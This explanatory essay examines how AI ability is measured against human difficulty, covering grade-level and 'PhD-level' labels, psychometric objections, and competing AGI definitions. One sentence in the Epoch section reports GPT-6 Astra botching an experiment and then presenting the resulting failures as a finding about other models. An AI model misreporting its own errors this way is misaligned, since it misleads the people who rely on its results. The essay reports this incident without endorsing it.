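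A model's internal activity can be a better guide to difficulty than its stated opinion. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained *probes*, simple statistical models that read a language model's internal activity just before it starts to answer. They used about 4,000 problems from a US school maths competition and measured human difficulty from students' results. One probe estimated how hard students found a problem (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87), and another estimated how often the model itself would succeed (0.40 to 0.64). So the same internal activity contained separate information about human difficulty and about the model's own chances of success.

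For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the probe trained on the model's own results predicted failures better than human difficulty did at every reasoning setting. Both methods predicted failures less well with more reasoning. The correlation of the probe's estimates with human difficulty fell from about 0.65 to 0.45, and their correlation with the model's real success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40. Some of that decline may be a ceiling effect, and five attempts per problem give only a rough success rate. Probes also require access to a model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have. Zhou and colleagues note that training with human feedback can make a model's own confidence less reliable, and they recommend using human difficulty when there is no good measure of confidence.

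For an ordinary user, the most practical predictor is the model's record on similar questions. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, measured how far success on one request carries over to a slightly different one. They took 541 simple instructions, such as writing a blog post of at least 400 words, and made ten versions of each, including the original. GPT-5 followed 95.9% of the original instructions, but it followed all ten versions of only about 78%. If it had failed at random on 4.1% of all versions, that figure would have been about 66%. Its failures were therefore concentrated on certain instructions, so success on one version helps predict success on another. But after GPT-5 had followed an original instruction, it still had an 18% chance of failing at least one of the nine variations.

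A record takes time to build, while human difficulty is available from the first day. Human difficulty works best for comparing questions of the same kind that differ greatly in difficulty, and for models that still fail fairly often. It doesn't reliably predict whether a model that does well at one kind of task will do well at another, as the brand assignment showed. It also doesn't show how many mistakes to expect on easy questions, but users can find that out by checking a random sample of easy answers. If 300 answers contain no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 1%. At the 2% error rate in the example of 1,000 questions, a sample that size would contain about six mistakes, enough to show that the company shouldn't leave the rest unchecked.

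## Grade level, age and PhD level as measures of a machine

Companies and commentators often sum up a model by comparing it with a kind of person, such as a smart high-school student or someone with a PhD. Scales that do this are *human-referenced*. METR's time horizons, measured in hours of human work, are also human-referenced, but far more people encounter labels based on schooling. These labels encourage users to expect a model to succeed and fail where that kind of person would. That expectation misled many participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments.

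### How the scales work for people

In the early 1900s, the French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon arranged tasks by the age at which children can usually do them. *The Binet-Simon Measuring Scale for Intelligence*, a 1911 article, describes 56 tasks and questions for ages 3 to 13, which let an examiner compare a child with the average child of the same age. A seven-year-old who could do only what an average five-year-old can do had a *mental age* of five.

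Today a publisher gives a test to a *norm group*, a sample meant to represent the people who will take it later. The publisher works out the typical score for each age or school grade, then translates later scores into the age or grade where they are typical. A textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the example of a *grade equivalent* of 3.7, which is the performance expected of a third-grade pupil in the seventh month of the school year. The result also depends on the norm group, so the same pupil gets a lower grade equivalent if the sample happens to contain stronger readers.

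### Old objections from psychology

In *The Mental Age Concept* (1926), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone called mental age a failure, partly because psychologists were using two definitions that give different numbers. The usual definition is the age at which a score is average. The other is the average age of everyone who gets that score. Suppose the children taking a test have an average age of 8, with a standard deviation of 2 years. Their scores rise by 10 points per year of age, and the correlation between age and score is 0.8. A child who gets the average score of ten-year-olds has a mental age of 10 by the usual definition. But many bright eight-year-olds get that score too, so the average age of everyone who gets it is only about 9.3.

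The definitions don't work for adults. If average scores stop rising at 16, average 16-year-olds and average 40-year-olds get the same score, so that score corresponds to a mental age of 16, 40 or anything in between. A higher score doesn't correspond to any age. The same problem arises with the strongest models. Gemini 3.1 Pro got nearly all the text-only questions right on the first German medical exam, and that is probably not a typical score in any year of medical school.

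Thurstone wanted to replace mental age with percentiles. A child at the 70th percentile does better than 70% of children of the same age, and the same measure works for adults. It would work for a machine too, but a machine has no age group, so someone has to choose which people to rank it against.

Test publishers now warn against age and grade equivalents. Pearson's *Interpretation problems of age and grade equivalents* gives figures for the Peabody Picture Vocabulary Test, in which people match words to pictures. Raising a score from 50 to 55 raises the age equivalent by four months, from 4 years to 4 years 4 months. Raising it from 165 to 170 adds almost two years, from 16 years 4 months to 18 years 2 months, because vocabulary grows more slowly at that age. So a "year" isn't a fixed amount of ability, and Pearson concludes that nobody should add, subtract or average these equivalents.

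These measures are also imprecise. According to Echternacht (1989), in *Interpreting Test Scores for Compensatory Education Students*, 95% of a pupil's scores on a typical school test would fall within a range of 10 points. If the vocabulary test is about as precise, a 16-year-old's age equivalent could be wrong by almost two years in either direction. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How we should better comprehend grade level reading* (2026) criticizes people for treating reading levels like laboratory measurements when a pupil's health or hunger on the day can affect the score.

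Even a precise grade equivalent is easy to misread. In the Hong Kong textbook's example, James, a fourth-grade pupil, has a grade equivalent of 6.0 in reading. He did as well on the fourth-grade test as a sixth-grade pupil would be expected to, but the test included no sixth-grade work, so his score doesn't show that he can do it, and he may not be able to. The term "at grade level" is also confusing. Echternacht explains that in testing it means the 50th percentile, so about half of all pupils are below grade level by definition, however well they read.

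Comparing different grades on one scale requires evidence even when all the test-takers are children. American Institutes for Research's *Validity Issues Involved in Cross-Grade Statements About NAEP Results* discusses the main national tests in the United States, whose scales seem to run continuously from fourth grade to twelfth. Support for treating the scales as continuous has varied over the years, and the essay calls for researchers to gather the evidence.

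### The assumption that a machine breaks

A total score can indicate a grade level only if people with that total get roughly the same questions right. This is mostly true of people, because someone who can answer the hard questions can usually answer the easy ones. For example, schools teach fractions before algebra, and algebra uses fractions. Test designers reinforce the pattern by dropping questions that strong pupils miss about as often as weak ones.

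Some tests skip the easy questions because they assume that a person who can answer harder ones would get them right. On the Peabody Picture Vocabulary Test, the examiner starts with words suited to the person's age and, if the person does well, counts all the easier words as correct.

Here is how the assumption can fail. A test has 100 questions in four bands of rising difficulty, and a pupil and a machine both take it:

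| Band | Questions | Pupil's correct answers | Machine's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Fairly easy | 25 | 22 | 15 |
| Fairly hard | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Hardest | 25 | 3 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 60 |

If 60 is the typical score at the start of sixth grade, the pupil and the machine both get a grade equivalent of 6.0. But the machine missed ten of the easiest questions, all of which the pupil got right, and solved five times as many of the hardest ones as the pupil did. A teacher who relied on the grade would trust the machine with work it often gets wrong and wouldn't give it the hard questions it can answer. The Rasch model would not distinguish the two either, because it gives the same ability estimate to everyone with the same total on the same questions.

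In one of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, the AI succeeded equally often on easy and hard maths questions. Most models that researchers have tested on exams do somewhat worse on the questions that people find hard.

*Person-fit statistics* can detect such patterns by measuring how surprising a test-taker's answers are, given the total score. If pupils who score 60 usually get 96% of the 25 questions in the easiest band right, and their mistakes are independent, such a pupil would miss ten or more of those questions about once in 50 million tests. *Applying IRT to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (Strugatski and Alexandron, 2025) used person-fit statistics to look for students who cheat with AI on multiple-choice tests. It found clear differences between people's answers and those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The chatbots' patterns also differed from each other, so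 there may be no single "machine" pattern for a new scale to use.

### Checking whether a question works the same way for both groups

Analysts normally check individual questions for differential item functioning, which means that a question's relative difficulty differs between groups. They compare people from two groups who did equally well on the rest of the test. For example, if a maths question contains difficult English, non-native speakers may do worse on it than native speakers with the same score on the other questions.

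Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (2026), applied this check to students and chatbots. They fitted the following formula to each question:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × rest score + c × group + d × (rest score × group)

The rest score is the number of other questions the test-taker got right, and the group is 0 for people and 1 for chatbots. If c and d are both zero, people and chatbots with the same rest score are equally likely to get the question right. If c is −1 and d is zero, and 80% of students with a certain rest score get the question right, only about 60% of chatbots with that score do. If d isn't zero, the gap between the groups depends on the rest score.

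One test had 22 high-school chemistry questions, which 931 students had answered. Six chatbots, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, took it 20 times each. The chatbots averaged 76% and the students 71%, so a grade-level label would have put them close together. But how hard a question was for the students had almost no relation to how hard it was for the chatbots (the rank correlation was about 0.04). With so few questions, the true correlation could be somewhat higher, but it's very unlikely to be strong.

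The check flagged ten of the chemistry questions. Two chemistry education experts examined the flagged questions, including these:

| What the question required | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| Applying conservation of matter to a whole experiment | 48.4% | 97.9% |
| Following a solution's concentration through several steps | 42.9% | 91.7% |
| Working out which substance gains electrons and which loses them | 37.4% | 80.2% |
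| Interpreting simplified pictures of solutions (two questions) | 91.8% and 96.8% | 47.9% and 66.7% |
| Seeing what "measured under the same conditions" implies about gases | 78.3% | 36.5% |

The experts thought the chatbots did well where formal rules apply and avoided traps based on common student misconceptions, but had trouble with pictures, subtle wording and long calculations. The experts already knew which side had done better on each question, so they may have too easily found explanations that fit.

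There are good reasons to trust the flags. When Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random groups of people and repeated the analysis 50 times, the method flagged nothing on their other test, a university entrance exam in maths. On the chemistry test, it wrongly flagged a few questions in more than 10% of the runs, but those questions didn't separate strong students from weak ones. An older, simpler method flagged more questions, and on every question that both methods flagged, they disagreed about whether people or chatbots had the advantage. That looks more like mixed-up labels than a real conflict, and the raw chemistry scores support the newer method.

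A weakness of the approach is that it needs most questions to work the same way for both groups. When ten out of 22 don't, a student and a chatbot with the same rest score may have answered quite different questions correctly. Twenty runs of one chatbot are also less informative than twenty students, because the runs tend to repeat the same mistakes.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that a human test measures the same thing in a machine only if people and machines with the same level of a trait, such as intelligence, have the same chance of giving each answer. They want researchers to demonstrate this property, called *measurement invariance*, before comparing scores. One of their examples is a personality questionnaire on which some items are scored in reverse. A model that gives the same answer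 to every item can get an average human score, though it may have nothing like an average human personality.

This argument is strongest for traits that nobody can observe directly. A model that answers 90% of a set of chemistry questions correctly can answer most of those questions, whatever they measure in people. Concluding anything more from the score requires the extra evidence, and labels such as "high-school level" depend on such conclusions.

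### From preschooler to PhD

The best-known school-grade scale for AI comes from *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It compares OpenAI's models to children of increasing age. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar comparison when GPT-5 launched in August 2025, according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*.

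| Model | Aschenbrenner | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Preschooler | – |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Elementary-school pupil | High-school student |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Smart high-school student | College student |
| GPT-5 (2025) | – | PhD-level expert |

Altman's and Aschenbrenner's scales place GPT-3 several years of schooling apart. Altman described how the models felt to talk to, while Aschenbrenner placed GPT-2 and GPT-3 by asking what would be impressive if a child did it. Neither used a norm group. GPT-2 could write a fairly coherent paragraph about the American Civil War, which no preschooler could do, but it could barely count to five, which many preschoolers can do.

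The label for GPT-4 had better support, since the model scored higher than the vast majority of high-school students on tests such as the SAT and the Advanced Placement exams. Aschenbrenner still called such comparisons "difficult and flawed" and described GPT-4 as uneven, but he thought most of its limits came from how people used it rather than from a lack of raw intelligence.

Aschenbrenner then predicted another jump by 2027 as large as the one from preschooler to high-school student. Pearson's warning about subtracting ages applies here, because nobody knows how large that jump was or what an equal one would look like. The forecast is based mainly on the growth of computing power and better algorithms, so it doesn't depend entirely on the school labels. But an August 2024 article in Lawfare pointed out that the high-school comparison is the baseline of the argument, and called it a leap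 of faith.

By 2025 the claims had become broader. According to PBS's *OpenAI releases hotly anticipated GPT-5 update*, Altman called GPT-5 "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything, any area you need, on demand". A month earlier Elon Musk had described the chatbot Grok as "better than PhD level in everything". The philosopher Carissa Véliz told the BBC that the launch of GPT-5 might be mostly marketing.

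### GPQA and what a doctorate certifies

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) uses the phrase "PhD-level intelligence" in a passage about the model's conversational style and cites no test for it. The closest thing to a measurement of it is GPQA, a benchmark of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Aschenbrenner reports that people with PhDs in the relevant subject get about 80% right. People with PhDs in other sciences barely beat random guessing, even when they use Google and spend more than 30 minutes on a question. Claude 3 Opus scored about 60% in 2024, and GPT-5 pro, the version of GPT-5 that reasons longest, scored 88.4% without tools in August 2025.

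GPT-5 pro did better than specialists on questions from their own subjects, and it did so in three subjects, which hardly any person could. "PhD-level" understates that result. But GPQA contains only hard questions, so relying on it is like testing the machine on the hardest band in the four-band example and assuming its results on the other three. Chemists with PhDs can also read a graph, follow a rope through a tangle and tell the time from a clock, so nobody would think of testing them on those tasks.

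*GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that GPT-5 at high reasoning effort solved 65.7% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only 9.9% of those in ARC-AGI-2. At launch, GPT-5 was described as an "expert in anything", but it did far worse than an ordinary adult on ARC-AGI-2, which needs no expertise. Newer models have since mastered both sets.

A doctorate also certifies much more than the ability to answer exam questions. A doctoral student usually spends several years on an unsolved problem, decides which approaches are worth trying, finds that some fail, and defends the result before experts. GPQA measures none of this. Models have made very uneven progress on this kind of research since 2025. In mathematics they have proved theorems far beyond an ordinary doctoral thesis, so "PhD-level" is now too low a label for the best models. But models did badly when METR asked them to design AI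 evaluations, a normal task for a researcher in that field.

### Where the labels work

The labels are easier to understand than test scores, since everyone has met a high-school student and very few people know what 88.4% on GPQA means. They can also describe a trend that no single test could measure, because GPT-2 would have scored close to zero on most of the exams that GPT-4 passed, and GPT-4's successors answer nearly every question on them correctly. Aschenbrenner used the trend to make a testable forecast that models would master GPQA within a generation or two, and GPT-5 pro passed the specialists' score a little over a year later.

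Within a narrow subject, a label can be fairly accurate. It works best where the model and students find the same questions hard, because the model then makes most of its mistakes where a teacher would expect them. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, models and students agreed more closely on which questions were hard in SAT maths than in the US medical licensing exam, though the agreement was weak even in maths. A school-grade label for maths would therefore mislead people less than calling a model "as good as a medical student".

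Aschenbrenner defended the label for GPT-4 by arguing that the model's weaknesses came mostly from how people used it, and later models also give this some support. For example, GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that preserved its reasoning. But better use of a model doesn't fix every weakness, as GPT-5.5's trouble with tangled ropes showed.

### What a sound claim would state

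A claim that a model performs like a certain kind of person needs four pieces of information:

- which tasks the model attempted, and how many of each kind
- which people it is being compared with, and how they did on the same tasks
- the conditions, such as the date, the model's settings, the time limit and any tools
- how much the results vary between kinds of task and between easy and hard items

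The mix of tasks in a test can change a model's score a lot. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU, a popular set of exam questions, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A model that gets 90% in law and 50% in chemistry averages 84% across the two subjects. A model with those scores reversed averages 56%, although there is no reason to think that law is a better sign of intelligence than chemistry.

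OpenAI came closer to a sound claim elsewhere in its announcement of GPT-5. It reported that GPT-5 matched or outperformed experts in roughly half the cases on an internal test of work from more than 40 occupations. This claim specifies the tasks and the comparison group, and implies that the experts did better in the other half. A reader would still want to know which occupations those cases came from and how bad the worst answers were.

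A writer could replace "PhD-level" with specific test results for models and people. For example, in August 2025, GPT-5 pro answered 88.4% of GPQA's science questions without tools, compared with about 80% for people with PhDs in the subject. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort solved 9.9% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 66% for the average person. This description is longer, but it doesn't suggest that the model is an expert in everything.

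A percentile within a named group, as Thurstone recommended, is also better than a grade, and some proposed levels of general intelligence are based on percentiles. But a percentile calculated from a total score, like a grade, hides how performance varies with difficulty. The pupil and the machine that both scored 60 would get the same percentile, even though the pupil scored 100%, 88%, 40% and 12% in the four bands, from easiest to hardest, and the machine scored 60% in each. The machine's 60% in the easiest band shows that its answers to easy questions need checking as well as its answers to hard ones.

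## Whether a model can be called human-level overall

Whether a model is "human-level" overall depends on how one combines its results on tasks where it far outperforms people with its results on tasks where it does much worse. A single label for every kind of task hides these differences, even more than a label for one kind of task does.

Suppose people score 100 on each of ten tasks, and a machine scores 110 on nine of them and 10 on the tenth:

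| Way of combining the ten scores | Machine's result | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks on which it beats people | 9 of 10 | Above |
| Average | 100 | Equal |
| Average, with no credit for anything over 100 | 91 | Somewhat below |
| Harmonic mean | 55 | Well below |
| Lowest score | 10 | Far below |

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats several of these methods as versions of one formula. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the usual name for AI that matches people across the board.) The formula is:

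combined score = (average of scoreᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and with p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, in which low scores count for more. As p becomes more negative, the result approaches the lowest score. The paper plots each model's result over a range of p values, which shows how quickly its score falls as strengths count for less. The right value of p depends on how far a strength should make up for a weakness, which mathematics can't determine.

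The same machine's average also changes with the list of tasks. If someone splits the tenth task into two and the machine scores 10 on both, its average drops to about 92. If they split one of the other nine instead, the average rises to almost 101.

Real rankings have the same problem. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra initially led the index with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on the software benchmarks alone. A programmer who chose by overall score would have picked the model that scored lower on software.

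### Definitions that allow no gaps

The strictest of the well-known standards comes from the ARC Prize Foundation. Its president, Greg Kamradt, told Scientific American that AGI will exist when nobody can come up with problems that people can do and AI cannot. This standard judges a machine by its lowest score on anything people can do, so the machine in the example could not meet it through skill at the other nine tasks. Kamradt calls the ability to pass graduate exams but not simple puzzles "spiky intelligence".

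One task is enough to refute a claim that AI has met this standard, and such tasks were still easy to find in late 2026, for example in HumanSightBench. In OpenAI's announcement of Astra, Kamradt says the model in effect matched people on ARC-AGI-3, but the definition covers every other task as well. It is much harder to say what would show that AI has met the standard, because designers would have to search for a human advantage and fail, and the definition doesn't specify how long they must search.

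The standard also compares one machine with all people combined. No one can solve every problem that other people can, so every person would fail the same test.

Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, instead compare AI with a single person. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they adapt tests based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the leading account of how human mental abilities are organised. Models score from 0% to 100%, and 100% means AGI. The score covers ten areas, each worth 10%, including mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory storage (Reynolds, 2025, *From Checklists to Clusters*). Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-5, which were strong in areas that rely on knowledge but had serious weaknesses elsewhere, especially in storing new long-term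 memories.

Reynolds objects to weighting the ten areas equally. A model with 90% for processing speed and 0% for long-term memory storage still gets 9 points for its speed, although it can't retain anything new from one session to the next. This is a fair criticism of scores below 100%, since a model with 90% in every area and a model with 100% in nine areas and 0% for memory storage would both score 90%. But it doesn't apply to the pass mark of 100%, which a model can reach only with full marks in all ten areas, because each area contributes at most 10 points.

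The claim that a model is AGI in this sense is therefore testable, because it is true if and only if the model gets full marks in every area. A model that relies on notes in place of memory is harder to judge. Reynolds describes long inputs and outside storage as ways to "fake persistence", but GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when its harness preserved its reasoning. If such aids let a model with no memory of its own do everything a well-educated adult does, its low score would be a poor measure of its usefulness. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out a similar gap in the definition, which doesn't state whether performing well when prompted is enough.

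*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes an even stricter standard. It scores a system in each family of abilities, such as reasoning or tool use, by its worst result on any set of tests in that family. The system must pass a threshold in every family, but the thresholds can differ, so a designer could require a higher score in reasoning than in social interaction.

### Grading by percentile

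Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grades instead of a single pass mark. Their "Levels of AGI" rate both how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers (*On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025). A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th (*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, 2024). Deep Blue and AlphaGo count as Virtuoso, but only as narrow systems, because each played a single game. In 2024 no system had yet qualified as Competent across a wide range of tasks.

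This position is closest to counting tasks. A model at the 99th percentile in mathematics doesn't get a higher grade in anything else, but one bad task doesn't necessarily disqualify it. The machine in the example beats people on nine tasks out of ten and might well pass as Competent. The cut-offs don't settle whether nine out of ten is general enough, so someone still has to choose the tasks and the number required. After that, this position is the easiest of the four to test, because a model's grade is wrong if enough skilled people outperform it on the chosen tasks.

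*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) keeps the percentiles but reports a profile of ten mental faculties, such as reasoning and attention, compared with a sample of people. One of its hypothetical systems is above the median person on all ten. If that were the definition of human-level, most people wouldn't meet it. If the ten faculties were unrelated, one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be only about one in 11, assuming normally distributed scores.

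### The argument that people have gaps too

The case that AI is already human-level depends heavily on the fact that nobody is good at everything. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*. The group, made up of two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, starts from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. According to Erika Johnson's article for UC San Diego, they require strong performance in several areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, but not perfection or mastery of everything, since no individual has either.

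They don't propose a formula. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that there is no "bright line" test and that any exact threshold is arbitrary. People clearly have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't, however good it is at sums. So strengths can make up for weaknesses, but one enormous strength isn't enough. In between, Chen and colleagues look at increasingly demanding kinds of evidence:

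- ordinary literacy and conversation, including passing as human in a Turing test, which GPT-4.5 did 73% of the time in 2025
- expert work, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields
- revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make

They judged in February 2026 that the leading models had passed the first two. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is a good argument that AI has now reached the third, at least in mathematics.

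Because there is no threshold, a failure at one task can't refute this position. To refute it, a critic would have to find a broad kind of ordinary thinking that models can't do, and show that we would deny general intelligence to a person who couldn't do it. In the comments on the Daily Nous article, David Duffy compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that damages memory, and argues that such people are still generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues would count the same memory weakness as a failure in one of their ten areas.

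Other commenters thought the argument changes its standard partway through. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what people can do, but then say that requiring a body is biased towards humans, even though controlling a body is something people can do.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a more serious objection, that we judge a person's intelligence partly from knowing that they are a person. An enormous table of stored answers could produce good conversation without any intelligence. His point also applies to inferring easy abilities from hard ones. If someone wins an olympiad medal, we can assume that they can count coffee mugs, because practically everyone who can do the first can do the second. We can't assume this of a machine, so the same medal is weaker evidence of general ability. Chen and colleagues could reply that we can test the easier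 abilities directly, but those tests are where the remaining gaps appear.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The four positions also lead to different readings of the same evidence. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* how well AI models did work that Epoch AI's staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the setup in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning research. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without help. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

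In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task.

A model can score 82% on average and still fail every task, because an employee's work has to be right in all important respects. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time. In the October round, Astra ran a small experiment but gave the models it was testing so little room to write that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models, which left the parts of the experiment it did correctly of little use to someone who wanted the result.

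Under ARC Prize's definition, these results are enough to show that AI has not reached human level, because people can do the tasks and AI can't. Hendrycks and colleagues could see the results as more evidence of an uneven profile, since models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgment. However, each task mixes several abilities, so a failure doesn't show which one was missing. On Morris and colleagues' levels, the results suggest that the models fall below the typical skilled adult at this kind of work, but calculating a percentile would require scores from a group of people who attempted the same tasks under the same conditions.

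Chen and colleagues could accept all the results and keep their conclusion. Most adults would fail these tasks too, and nobody thinks that they lack general intelligence. New employees also get feedback and a second try. The results are also somewhat selective, because Epoch had removed a chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably on its first attempt, a step Epoch now partly automates. In the November test, two Claude models also matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

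Results are similar for whole projects from paid freelance work. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compared AI's work with a professional's on the same projects. When the benchmark came out, the best AI did as well as the professional on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, which is rapid progress, but it still fell short of the professional on about five in six projects.

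### Whether a strength can make up for a weakness

Much of this disagreement would remain even if Chen and colleagues agreed with Hendrycks and colleagues about every test result. They would still disagree about whether great ability in mathematics can make up for a poor memory. More testing won't answer that question, because it is partly about what "intelligence" means. For someone deciding whether to use a model, the more practical question is whether the job depends on the model's weakest ability.

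Suppose an analyst writes reports in ten steps and gets each step right 95% of the time. A model gets each of the first nine steps right 99% of the time, but gets the tenth, choosing which findings matter, right only 20% of the time. Suppose also that a report is good only if every step is right, and that mistakes are independent.

| Who does the work | Chance of a good report |
|---|---|
| Analyst | 60% |
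| Model | 18% |
| Model for nine steps, analyst for choosing the findings | 87% |

The model is far below human level for a company that wants reports written overnight with nobody checking them, but for an analyst who wants help, it is better than a human colleague for nine-tenths of the work.

The second use works only if the analyst knows which step to keep. Human difficulty is not a reliable guide to which step that is, and the model may not point out its own gaps. If the analyst takes over one of the other nine steps by mistake, the chance of a good report is still only 18%. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously hard literature course as a website. The first version was accurate but dull, and the second was a childish game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem in minutes once Mollick described it, but had not identified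 any of them itself. Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI, which he defines as matching most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. That definition allows a few weaknesses.

A model's weakest ability matters most when someone is looking for it. KataGo is superhuman for a player who wants to analyse an ordinary game, but its strength in ordinary positions is little help to someone who has bet on it against an opponent who knows the ring attack.
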